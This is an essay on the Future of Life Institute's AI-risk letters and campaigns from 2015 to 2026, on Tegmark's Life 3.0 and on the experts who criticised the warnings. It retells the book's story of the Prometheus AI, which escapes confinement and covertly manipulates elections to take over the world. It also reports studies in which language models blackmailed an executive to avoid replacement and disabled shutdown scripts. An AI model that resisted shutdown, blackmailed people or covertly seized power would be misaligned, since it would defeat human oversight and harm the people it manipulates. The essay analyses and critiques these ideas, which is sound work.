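On 15 January Musk, who had spoken at the conference, promised the institute $10 million for research. In the institute's announcement, which appears in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015).

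Musk's gift was very large for such a small field. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift could have funded both for five years.

The coverage again turned to robots. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, though that aim appears nowhere in the letter. Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* said Musk wanted to keep AI from "going full Skynet", another *Terminator* reference, and added that Hawking was terrified too. Its last point was that plenty of researchers had signed a letter, although Musk had cited them as his reason for giving.

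The institute then invited research proposals, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, added money. By July the institute had chosen 37 projects, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. One was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Another $1.5 million was for a planned joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the amount as £1 million and names the recipients as the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER.

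The donors and recipients knew each other well. Tallinn had helped to found both CSER and the institute now awarding it a grant. Musk was one of CSER's advisers, and CSER had helped to organise the conference before his gift. Some overlap was unavoidable because very few places studied the subject, and most of the 37 projects had nothing to do with CSER. Still, the Oxford and Cambridge grant is weak evidence that the conference won over anyone new. The signatures of Hinton, LeCun and the president of the AAAI are better evidence.

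### Who persuaded whom

The order of events seems to suggest that famous outsiders drew AI researchers into the subject, though the letter may instead have succeeded because AI researchers helped to write it. The op-ed appeared under Hawking's name in May 2014, he gave the BBC his warning in December, and in January 2015 the leaders of the field signed a letter that Tegmark, a cosmologist, had organised.

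But some of those leaders had taken up the question before Hawking made it famous. The letter refers to an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which met in 2008 and 2009. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired it, both served on the organising committee for Puerto Rico. Musk's gift does not seem to have depended on a physicist either, since he explained it by appealing to the authority of AI researchers, not Hawking's.

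The panel, however, had not produced thousands of signatures or $10 million. Tegmark brought together people who rarely met, secured Tallinn as a sponsor and got Musk to attend. None of this depended on his knowledge of cosmology, though his MIT professorship surely made people more likely to answer his emails. Hawking's fame may also have helped unintentionally. By January 2015 AI researchers had put up with months of headlines about the end of the human race, and a sober letter under their own names gave them a chance to say something more sensible.

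The evidence therefore favours the second explanation, with Tegmark's organising as a necessary part of it. The letter was also very easy to sign, because it asked for more research and researchers seldom object to that. The institute did not make a much harder request, one that might slow down the researchers' own work, until 2023.

### Asilomar and the six-month pause

In July 2015 the institute published a separate letter against autonomous weapons. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute still describes the principles as its best-known work, but following them was voluntary.

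By March 2023, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, the most capable language model of the time, and its competitors were trying to catch up. In a new letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, according to Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The roughly 1,100 early signatories included Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They warned that AI threatened jobs and might already be on a path to a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation, a danger the institute had kept out of its 2015 letter.

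The demand for a six-month pause had two weaknesses. Nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be until it has been trained, so a laboratory could not know whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also gave no reason to think six months would be enough. In 2015 Hawking had said it might take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial. At best, the pause could have given the companies time to agree on some rules and shown that they could stop together.

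The 2023 letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to AFP's report in TAG24, *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, but Musk, who signed it, later founded the AI company xAI. Cuthbertson (2026), in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of a report for The Independent, says that the industry ignored the institute's appeals and that several signatories later started AI ventures. They may have signed in good faith, since someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still decide to race if nobody does. But when a signatory could profit from the race, the public could infer little from the signature about what that person would do.

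Rees signed a different statement that year. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rees had worried about all three dangers for twenty years. The statement did not include a call for a pause or any other specific measure. The Center listed Rees, a professor of physics, under "Other Notable Figures" and the podcaster Lex Fridman, who held a research post at MIT, as an "AI Scientist".

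### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025 the institute went much further than a pause, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be "done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), dated March 2026 on the institute's website, presents controllable AI tools for fields such as health, energy and education as the alternative.

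The two conditions reversed the burden of proof. In 2012 Price had argued that the lack of good reasons for confidence was enough to justify research into the danger. In 2025 the same lack of confidence was supposed to justify a ban. This is a much bigger demand, because research wastes little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, while a ban could delay real benefits for years. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or whether the ban would stay in place if a tenth of AI researchers still had doubts.

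Its supporters described the proposal in different ways. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it", while Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark's description is closer to the text, which calls for a "prohibition", but Russell's is closer to how the proposal would work if the safety problem could be solved soon.

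Wilczek signed this time, and the institute named him among the Nobel laureates who did. His optimism in 2019 had depended on machines taking decades or more to overtake people. According to the press release, leading AI experts now put superintelligence less than ten years away. His signature does not show whether he accepted that forecast, but if it were true, anyone who shared his earlier view would have good reason to support a delay.

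Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, as did many people with no connection to science. Castanet's headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, named the royal couple, where a report on AI ten years earlier would probably have named Hawking. The article also described the inclusion of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's supporters. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters later put the total at 134,015 signatures.

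On the same day, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, since the other 95 per cent would include people with no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for the statement.

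### Tegmark in 2026

Tegmark's next campaign was very different from the one he had begun in Puerto Rico. In March 2026 the institute helped to coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration calls for criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for AI. An $8 million advertising campaign targeted voters in five American states at the same time.

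According to Cuthbertson, the organisers deliberately left out industry representatives. In 2015, by contrast, five of the eleven members of Tegmark's organising committee had worked for Google or Microsoft. Tegmark has since told AFP that a few powerful companies were running a "race to replace" people. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House responded that the institute was spreading "doomerism" that would help China overtake the United States.

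On 15 September nearly 300 people attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Tegmark's cause had attracted political opponents, but WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little agreement between them about what to do. Sanders wanted a treaty with China and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the institute's own statement. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories, which would be very hard to combine with Sanders's treaty. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

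That autumn he told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that AI was already out of control, as the Greek site Newsbomb reported. He compared the situation to a Greek tragedy. The heads of the leading companies understood the danger, he said, but they did not trust each other, so none could stop. He wanted the rest of the world to intervene, and saw an important role for the Catholic Church in setting moral limits. His account helps explain why the 2023 letter failed, since it had asked companies to hold back when each feared being the only one to do so.

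In November Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic, an AI developer founded in 2021 with a reputation for caution, which was about to sell shares to the public. The statement, whose contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The list of signatories gives the two men's physics professorships next to their posts at the institute. It also includes Price, Dietterich, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Sheldon Glashow and Steven Pinker, who had taken the other side of Rees's bet about a biological disaster.

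In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" in private. He also said they boasted to prospective investors about their lead, but the article gives no evidence for this. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown before the September assembly. By Tegmark's account of the tragedy, such calls can be sincere and still change nothing. But if every company is trapped, frightening investors away from one may just help its rivals, unless those investors become wary of the others too.

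## Life 3.0: Tegmark's 2017 book

Tegmark had set out the reasoning behind these campaigns in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Knopf published in August 2017, seven months after the Asilomar conference. By then he had moved much of his research at MIT from cosmology to AI. In his institute's podcast interview about the book, *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), he said he did not tell readers whether to worry but described a controversy among AI researchers over when, if ever, superhuman machines would arrive and what would happen then. The book is less neutral than that, since it opens with a thriller in which a computer helps a few people take over the world.

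### The Omega team and Prometheus

In the story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, the Omega Team, a group of researchers at a large technology company, secretly builds an AI named Prometheus. It lacks many human skills but is very good at programming AI systems. The team has accepted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and expects a machine that can improve itself to pick up the other skills quickly. They also believe that if they don't build such a machine first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, and nine years later he described the heads of real AI companies as caught in a similar trap.

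The team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It finishes redesigning itself for the first time by ten, and it reaches version 5.0 by two in the afternoon and version 10.0 by nightfall. The redesigns come a little over an hour apart all day, so if progress is speeding up, as the team thinks, each one must bring a bigger gain than the last. In terms of Bostrom's formula, the difficulty of further improvement has to rise more slowly than the machine's ability. The gains must all come from better software, because the computers in the locked room stay the same.

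That evening Prometheus starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for chores such as transcribing recordings and labelling pictures. It can do about half the kinds of chore on offer. The team rents computers from Amazon to do the work under thousands of false names, and earns more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day. The hourly return is

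2^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

which would please an ordinary investor if it took a year. By Sunday the team is making $1 million a day. Tegmark gives no starting sum, but about $20,000 would do. Four rounds of doubling fit between Friday night and Sunday morning, and they would turn it into the $330,000 or so that the team needs for each eight-hour round.

The arithmetic is sound, but the market is a problem. Customers must have at least $1 million worth of suitable work a day, and neither they nor Amazon must notice a wave of fake workers. The team must also be the only one with such a machine. Now that anyone can rent a language model cheaply, customers have little reason to pay a middleman twice the cost of the computing.

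The team next considers computer games. It estimates that $1 million of computing could produce a game that earns $250 million in a week, but a security specialist objects. Nobody knows how the machine's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so the team keeps it "boxed", with no internet connection. The transcription software ran inside a simulated computer that let in one sound file, let out one text file and then wiped its memory, whereas a game would need full access to each player's computer. A film seems safer because people only watch it.

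On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy, and a few of them tear up at the end. Their streaming site opens the following Friday and charges 49 cents for each episode after the first in a series. It takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months, which at full price means over 200 million paid episodes a day. For this to work, the machine must learn to match Hollywood's quality within weeks, mostly by watching films, and the public must have time to watch far more television.

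Prometheus then writes research reports for new inventions. The team passes them to scientists it has hired in several places, pretending that the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. Within two years the engineers have built much better computer hardware, which the team keeps for Prometheus. Apparently unrelated companies start selling batteries that charge in under a minute and wire that superconducts at room temperature.

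This is the most doubtful step in the story. Tegmark explains that ordinary research is slow because it takes so much trial and error, whereas Prometheus "already had the next steps figured out". But a machine can't always predict how an untested material will behave if nobody has made the relevant measurements. A cleverer researcher may need far fewer experiments but would still need some, and a clinical trial of a new drug takes time however clever its inventor is.

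The team uses its money to gain political power. Its companies hire people who have lost their jobs to the new firms and pay them to improve their own communities. The poorer half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income, so the team can win its loyalty cheaply. Free news channels earn the public's trust and then, about two years after the launch, begin to persuade it. They promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, open borders and cuts in military spending. Most of the slogans weaken governments. Parties that adopt them keep winning elections, while an organisation called the Humanitarian Alliance gradually takes over the work of states. The few dictators who resist fall to coups or uprisings.

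At this point the story requires governments that do not fight back effectively. A nuclear-armed state might well try to find out who had bought up its television news. Tax inspectors, journalists and spies would also have to go years without noticing that one group owned all these companies.

Tegmark asks his readers whether something remotely like this could happen. As an exact forecast, the story would have poor odds. If it needed seven successful steps, each with an 80 per cent chance and none dependent on the others, the chance of all seven would be

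0.8^7 ≈ 21 per cent

The detail makes it feel more likely than that. But this calculation understates how likely the general idea is, because the team has other ways to make money. It turns to films only after ruling out games and the stock market. Some members recall that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions on the stock market.

The box is also less secure than the team thinks, because the team shows the machine's films to the world and builds data centres from its blueprints. Vinge's imaginary prisoner escaped by giving his slow-witted jailers helpful advice, and the team asks the machine for advice about everything. According to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review for New Left Review, Tegmark himself insists that Prometheus would escape sooner or later.

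In the book's opening story, the AI stays under the control of the team that owns it. The team ends up running the planet, although nobody elected its members and nobody outside it knows what they want.

### The three stages of life

The book's title comes from a classification of life that Tegmark explains in another excerpt, Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* He defines life very broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. He sorts living things by whether they can redesign their hardware, which is the body, and their software, which is everything they use to decide what to do, including knowledge and skills.

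Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution shaped both their hardware and their software. Many swim towards sugar by changing direction if there is less of it than a couple of seconds ago. This rule is written in their DNA, and no bacterium learns it.

People are Life 2.0. Evolution shaped their bodies, but they acquire most of their software by learning. Tegmark estimates that the connections in a human brain store about 100 terabytes of information, while human DNA stores about one gigabyte, a hundred thousand times less. A baby can't be born speaking perfect English because its genes have no room for the information. Learning also lets people adapt quickly. A girl who finds out she is allergic to peanuts stops eating them at once, whereas bacteria may need many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic.

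Life 3.0 would design its hardware too, so it could give itself a bigger brain or a body that survives in space. Tegmark admits the boundaries are fuzzy. Mice might count as 1.1 because they learn a little, and people with pacemakers might count as 2.1.

In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, Keating (2018) objected that this definition should count an electronic thermostat as alive but might exclude a bacterium. The reverse is true, because a bacterium copies itself and a thermostat does not. Impett objected more convincingly that Tegmark took the strict separation of hardware from software from present-day computers. Brains have no such separation, because learning French physically changes the connections between neurons.

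The classification still works as a loose description of what different creatures can change about themselves, but it adds little to the case that AI is dangerous. A machine that could not build its own chips would not be Life 3.0, yet it might be able to shut down a country's power grid.

### Intelligence without flesh

Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". This definition covers both a chess program and a prime minister, and it doesn't mention consciousness. A machine may be better than a person at some goals and worse at others, so intelligence in this sense has no single scale, which fits Hanson's objection to Bostrom.

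Tegmark next argues that none of this requires flesh. *Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017), a short essay for Edge, starts with waves. A physicist can calculate how sound fades or echoes without knowing what air is made of, because the wave's speed is the only property of the air in the equation. Physicists were using that equation before anyone had established that atoms exist. Computation is similar. Alan Turing proved that many kinds of machines are "universal", meaning that each can perform any computation that the others can. A program gives the same answer whether its computer uses transistors or beams of light, so engineers have been able to repeatedly replace the parts inside computers without changing the software.

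Nobody seriously disputes Turing's mathematical result, but it assumes unlimited time and memory, so it does not show that a machine would think quickly enough to be useful. To apply it to minds, Tegmark must also assume that thinking is a kind of computation. He bases this assumption on physics, as Wilczek did, and sees no sign of a "secret sauce" in the brain beyond its particles.

Tegmark goes further, writing that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett replied that this does not follow from Turing's proof, and that many AI researchers doubted whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching things. Impett was right about the logic, but the doubt about learning now looks much weaker, because language models have since learned a great deal from text, including how to write programs and solve difficult mathematical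 problems. The doubt applies better to manual skills such as plumbing, which people can't master by reading alone.

### Routes to superintelligence, and twelve aftermaths

Prometheus's overnight rise is one of several routes from human-level AI to superintelligence in the book. In the same chapter, Tegmark (2017) discusses a slow takeoff, in which several groups have powerful machines and none dominates. He also considers cyborgs, who combine human bodies with machines, and uploads, human minds copied onto computers.

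The speed matters because it determines how much a small lead is worth. Imagine two teams a month apart, whose machines double in ability every d days. The leader's advantage is

2^(30/d)

If a machine's ability doubles every day, a one-month lead makes it about a billion times as able as its rival. If ability doubles once a year, the same lead is worth only about 6 per cent. The book's fictional Omega team can take over the world because its machine improves at the faster rate. Its rivals would have had a good chance of catching up at the slower one.

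Tegmark did not say in the podcast which speed he expected. He reported that researchers polled at Asilomar typically guessed that human-level AI was some decades away. To anyone who put the chance of it at 1 per cent, he replied that people insure their houses even though the risk of fire is lower. The comparison is a fair reason to pay for some research, but it doesn't show how much, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody has a similar record for AI.

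The next chapter describes twelve possible aftermaths, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised for the institute.

| Aftermath | Who holds control | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | No single power; property rights keep the peace | They live alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI, openly | They live under strict rules, which most of them welcome |
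| Egalitarian utopia | No single power; nobody owns property | They live alongside cyborgs and uploads on a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | An AI that acts only to prevent another superintelligence | They have robot helpers, but technology stops advancing for good |
| Protector god | An AI, in secret | They are happy and feel in charge; many doubt that the AI exists |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | They prosper or suffer, depending on those people |
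| Conquerors | An AI | They all die, by a method they don't understand |
| Descendants | AIs | They die out gracefully, proud of their successors |
| Zookeeper | An AI | Some survive and feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | They live under watch and may not do certain AI research |
| Reversion | People who have given up modern technology | They live rather like the Amish |
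| Self-destruction | Nobody | They kill themselves off before building a superintelligence |

Tegmark says he described these futures because films make people dwell on disasters. He compares humanity to a student who is asked where she wants to be in twenty years and answers that she may have cancer or have been run over by a tractor. She needs a goal before she can plan around the dangers. A weakness of the list is that he gives no probabilities. When an interviewer asked whether some of the futures were more likely than others, he talked about jobs and weapons instead.

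People die out in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but others would also be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A surveillance state that lasted forever would qualify, as would a permanent return to farming with horses. The gatekeeper scenario might also qualify because it permanently ends technological progress, even though people could live very comfortably in it.

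The book's "1984" scenario has become awkward for Tegmark. It describes a police state that prevents superintelligence by banning certain research, and in 2025 his own institute called for a ban. That ban could be temporary, and a government can restrict the largest data centres without spying on everyone. But if computers improved enough for a small group to build a dangerous machine in a basement, enforcing the ban would require surveillance much closer to what he described in 2017.

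### The cosmic chapter

Tegmark then looks a billion years ahead. In the podcast he cheerfully admitted to having "unleashed my inner geek" in this chapter. Impett lists some of its contents, including power stations that run on black holes, boats to Alpha Centauri with sails pushed by lasers, and Dyson spheres, shells of collectors that catch all of a star's light. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so a complete shell would multiply the energy supply roughly twenty trillion times.

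Physics is a good guide to such upper limits and to how little of the available resources people have used so far, but not to whether anyone will build the shell. Like Rees's argument from deep time, the chapter's argument is about what is at stake, but it considers space as well as time. By Tegmark's figures, our galaxy has more than a billion pleasant planets, and there are about a hundred billion other galaxies. As far as anyone knows, they are all lifeless, and he concludes that our century on this planet may be the most significant in cosmic history.

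He also hopes that thinking on this scale will help people put aside their quarrels, since fighting over a piece of sand seems "pathetic" when there are so many galaxies. This is unconvincing because the people who live on that land can't move to another galaxy.

### Learning, adopting and retaining goals

Tegmark defines intelligence by goals, so he has to explain how matter can have them. He draws partly on Jeremy England, then a colleague at MIT, who argued that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse that energy. Living things do this very well, and they do more of it by copying themselves. Evolution later gave animals hunger, fear and lust as rough guides to surviving and reproducing. People have these feelings too, and they build machines to serve human purposes.

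Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017), a review by the science journalist Dan Falk, called England's work still controversial. Tegmark's warning doesn't depend on it. A heat-seeking missile behaves as though it wants to hit an aircraft, and it endangers the pilot whatever the ultimate origin of goals. The evolutionary part of the account is more relevant because it includes a failure. Natural selection favoured desires that led to reproduction, but humans invented contraception, which lets them satisfy those desires without reproducing.

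Tegmark divides the problem of making a machine's goals match ours into three parts. The machine must learn our goals, adopt them and retain them.

A machine that has not learned our goals may do harm through ignorance. Tegmark gives the example of autopilots. The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001 had computers on board, but nobody had given them a rule against hitting buildings. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a suicidal pilot, set a Germanwings autopilot to descend into the Alps, although the mountains were in its map. Tegmark thinks a few lines of code could have stopped him. That is too optimistic, because a rule that overrides the pilot can itself cause harm when its information is wrong. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software relying on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots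 tried to raise them.

A machine may also learn what people want without adopting those wishes as its own goals, much as a swindler understands his victims' wishes and exploits them. Getting a machine to adopt human goals now looks harder than getting it to learn them. Current language models have been trained on so much human writing that they can explain in detail why blackmail is wrong, but a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will behave accordingly.

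Finally, a machine that shares our goals today may lose them as it improves. Tegmark compares it to a child who grows bored with Lego. Small risks add up quickly here. If each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they survive a hundred redesigns is

0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent

At the pace of its first day, Prometheus would get through a hundred redesigns in under two weeks.

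Even solving all of this perfectly would not settle whose goals the machine should have. Tegmark asked in the podcast whether they should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of the terrorist group ISIS, and said that people like him should not decide this alone.

Getting the goals slightly wrong could be disastrous because of instrumental convergence, which gives machines with very different goals the same reasons to survive and gather resources. A machine is more likely to achieve most goals G if it is running:

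P(G | machine running) > P(G | machine off)

Resources help in much the same way. A machine with more money or computers can carry out every plan it could before and some new ones, so its best plan will be at least as good as before. In Bostrom's example, which Tegmark repeats, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips kills people to use their atoms.

The argument applies less well to a machine with a small task that it can finish in a minute, since it gains little from surviving for a century. Acquiring resources also has drawbacks, particularly if people notice and object. The phrase "most goals" can also mislead, because engineers do not choose goals at random and may be able to choose ones that make a machine accept correction. The argument therefore shows that resistance is a natural tendency that designers need to prevent, but not how difficult that will be.

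Little of this reasoning is original to Tegmark. Omohundro had described the drives to survive and acquire resources, and Bostrom had supplied the paper clip example and the general theory. Russell's main idea, which he developed in *Human Compatible*, was that engineers should stop giving machines rigid goals and instead build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by observing them. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. Tegmark's division into three parts makes these ideas easier to follow, but none of them depends on his work in physics.

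Researchers have since looked for this behaviour in real systems. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic described an experiment in which language models handled a fictional company's email. The models read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and models from several developers often tried to blackmail him. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems and told them during the work that their computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed not to.

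Both situations were artificial. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers, examined an earlier version of the shutdown test and found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. They concluded that the models had probably been confused about which instruction mattered more and had no drive to survive. This is a good reason not to describe the models as afraid of death, but it is less reassuring about Omohundro's argument that a machine would avoid being switched off simply because it has a task to finish.

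### Consciousness

Most of the book does not depend on its last chapter, which is about whether machines could have experiences. Tegmark said on the podcast that consciousness is a "complete red herring" for anyone worried about what a machine might do, because a person running from a missile does not ask how the missile feels.

Tegmark thinks it is important to know what is conscious. Doctors would like to know whether an unresponsive patient is aware, and the owner of a helpful robot would like to know whether switching it off is cruel. In his "enslaved god" scenario, humans control a superintelligent AI. If that AI had feelings, it would be the victim of a terrible crime rather than just a clever tool. The question matters most in his "descendants" scenario, in which machines replace humanity. If those machines had no experiences, he said, it would be as if the whole universe had died.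 This is his worst case, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*.

Rees had the same fear but suspected that consciousness might need a biological body, which Tegmark thinks it does not. In his Edge essay, Tegmark suggests that consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways. It would then depend on the pattern of processing rather than the material, so silicon could support it as well as neurons. This is a hypothesis, and he does not know which patterns produce consciousness. Philosophers who disagree with him dispute whether two computers performing the same calculation would also have the same experience. He hopes that experiments on human brains will narrow the possibilities before anyone builds a superintelligence.

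### Reviews and readers

Reviewers mostly liked the book, though some of the most favourable already had ties to its cause. Russell, who had signed the op-ed and advised Tegmark's institute, wrote in Nature that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise". The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed it in The Guardian, under a headline about "ignoring the AI apocalypse". Falk found it more grounded than Tegmark's previous book, on parallel universes, but warned that readers of Bostrom would recognise some of the material.

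Keating, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, found Tegmark's case for extreme care persuasive. He was irritated by "too much hagiography of Musk", by the many plugs for the Future of Life Institute, and by photographs and lists of people who had talked about AI over dinner. The complaint has some substance. Musk had given the institute $10 million, and the people acknowledged for commenting on drafts include Aguirre, Tallinn and Tegmark's wife, all co-founders of the institute, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher David Chalmers and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also read parts, but the list includes none of the AI researchers who had publicly dismissed the danger.

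Impett was much more hostile. He complained that the book had more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and hardly anything about their role in global capitalism. He placed Tegmark in a line of popular cosmologists from Carl Sagan to Hawking and Rees, and thought they dominate popular science because they can reel off fancies about space. The complaint about missing engineering is fair, and it matters most for the Prometheus story, in which nobody explains how the machine improves itself. It matters less for the argument about goals, which depends on what a capable machine would have reason to do. Impett's point about capitalism is also more relevant to the book than he allows, because the Omega team is a company that buys up the world.

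Tegmark wanted to give readers hopeful futures to aim for. But *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a later Physics Today review of *Human Compatible*, describes *Life 3.0* as mostly about how a superintelligence "might be horrible to us", although people live fairly comfortably in five of the book's twelve aftermath scenarios.

Life 3.0 sold well, spending two weeks on the main New York Times hardback bestseller list, though sales don't show whether buyers finished the book or changed their minds. Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018.

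In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, in fields from computing to literature, about the stories people tell about AI (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). One scholar, from the arts and humanities, said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contained "wonderful stories", which made the danger from human-level AI very easy to talk about, but that this did not mean human-level AI was "where the greatest risk lies".

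That remark is from one anonymous participant, but it fits what others in the study said. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and many wanted more attention to existing problems such as surveillance and bias. Some of their confidence now looks misplaced. A participant from the sciences called it "absolute nonsense" that AI could substitute for humans, because the systems of the time could do only narrow tasks, but within a few years language models were doing many kinds of office work. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what a group of insiders believed about AI stories and did not test whether the stories were accurate.

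The scholar's warning about vivid stories is still sound, as Prometheus shows. Readers remember the film that made Prometheus's creators cry, and may come away believing that an AI would take over through television. The book's more serious danger, a machine that understands what people want but pursues something else, is much harder to turn into a thriller.

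## The objection that they were not AI experts

Many AI researchers pointed out that the famous people giving the warnings did not work on AI, and this soon became a routine reply. Ford wrote in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that "none" of the very prominent public figures who had weighed in were "actual AI experts". This was true of Hawking and Rees, and in 2014 it was also true of Tegmark and Wilczek. Most critics also made a technical argument, and some of those arguments have held up much better than others.

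### The critics and their reasons

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, was one of the first to raise this objection. In a November 2014 Robohub article, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he complained about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI" and told them to relax. He thought they had misunderstood recent progress and did not realise that machines with intentions of their own were still far off.

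Two months later Bill Gates told Reddit users that he too was concerned. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) replied that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. The magazine had interviewed machine learning researchers, including Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun distinguished intelligence from autonomy, and the magazine gave the example of a search engine, which finds things faster than any person but will never develop a code of ethics. One researcher said the field was far from building a machine as intelligent as a mouse.

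That May the writer Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers, noted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted four people who were. One of them, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, drew the same distinction as LeCun, saying that people wrongly assume a smart computer will create its own goals. Naam added that companies have good commercial reason not to build a self-driving car that might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, because nobody wants one.

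The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, and it is a good reason to dismiss the film plot in which a computer wakes up and rebels. But it doesn't solve the control problem, which concerns goals that people gave the machine. Naam's commercial argument is also much weaker now. Companies compete to sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, because customers save little time if they have to approve every step.

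Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the exchange in *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview in Splinter. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His technical reason was that translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new algorithms.

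In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng added that almost all the economic value of the new methods came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people. The supply of labelled examples limits what such a program can learn. He saw no "realistic path" from there to a threat, and he worried that the fear was making leaders neglect job losses. But he did not oppose all research on the danger. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not mind other people starting committees on it, as long as he didn't have to join one.

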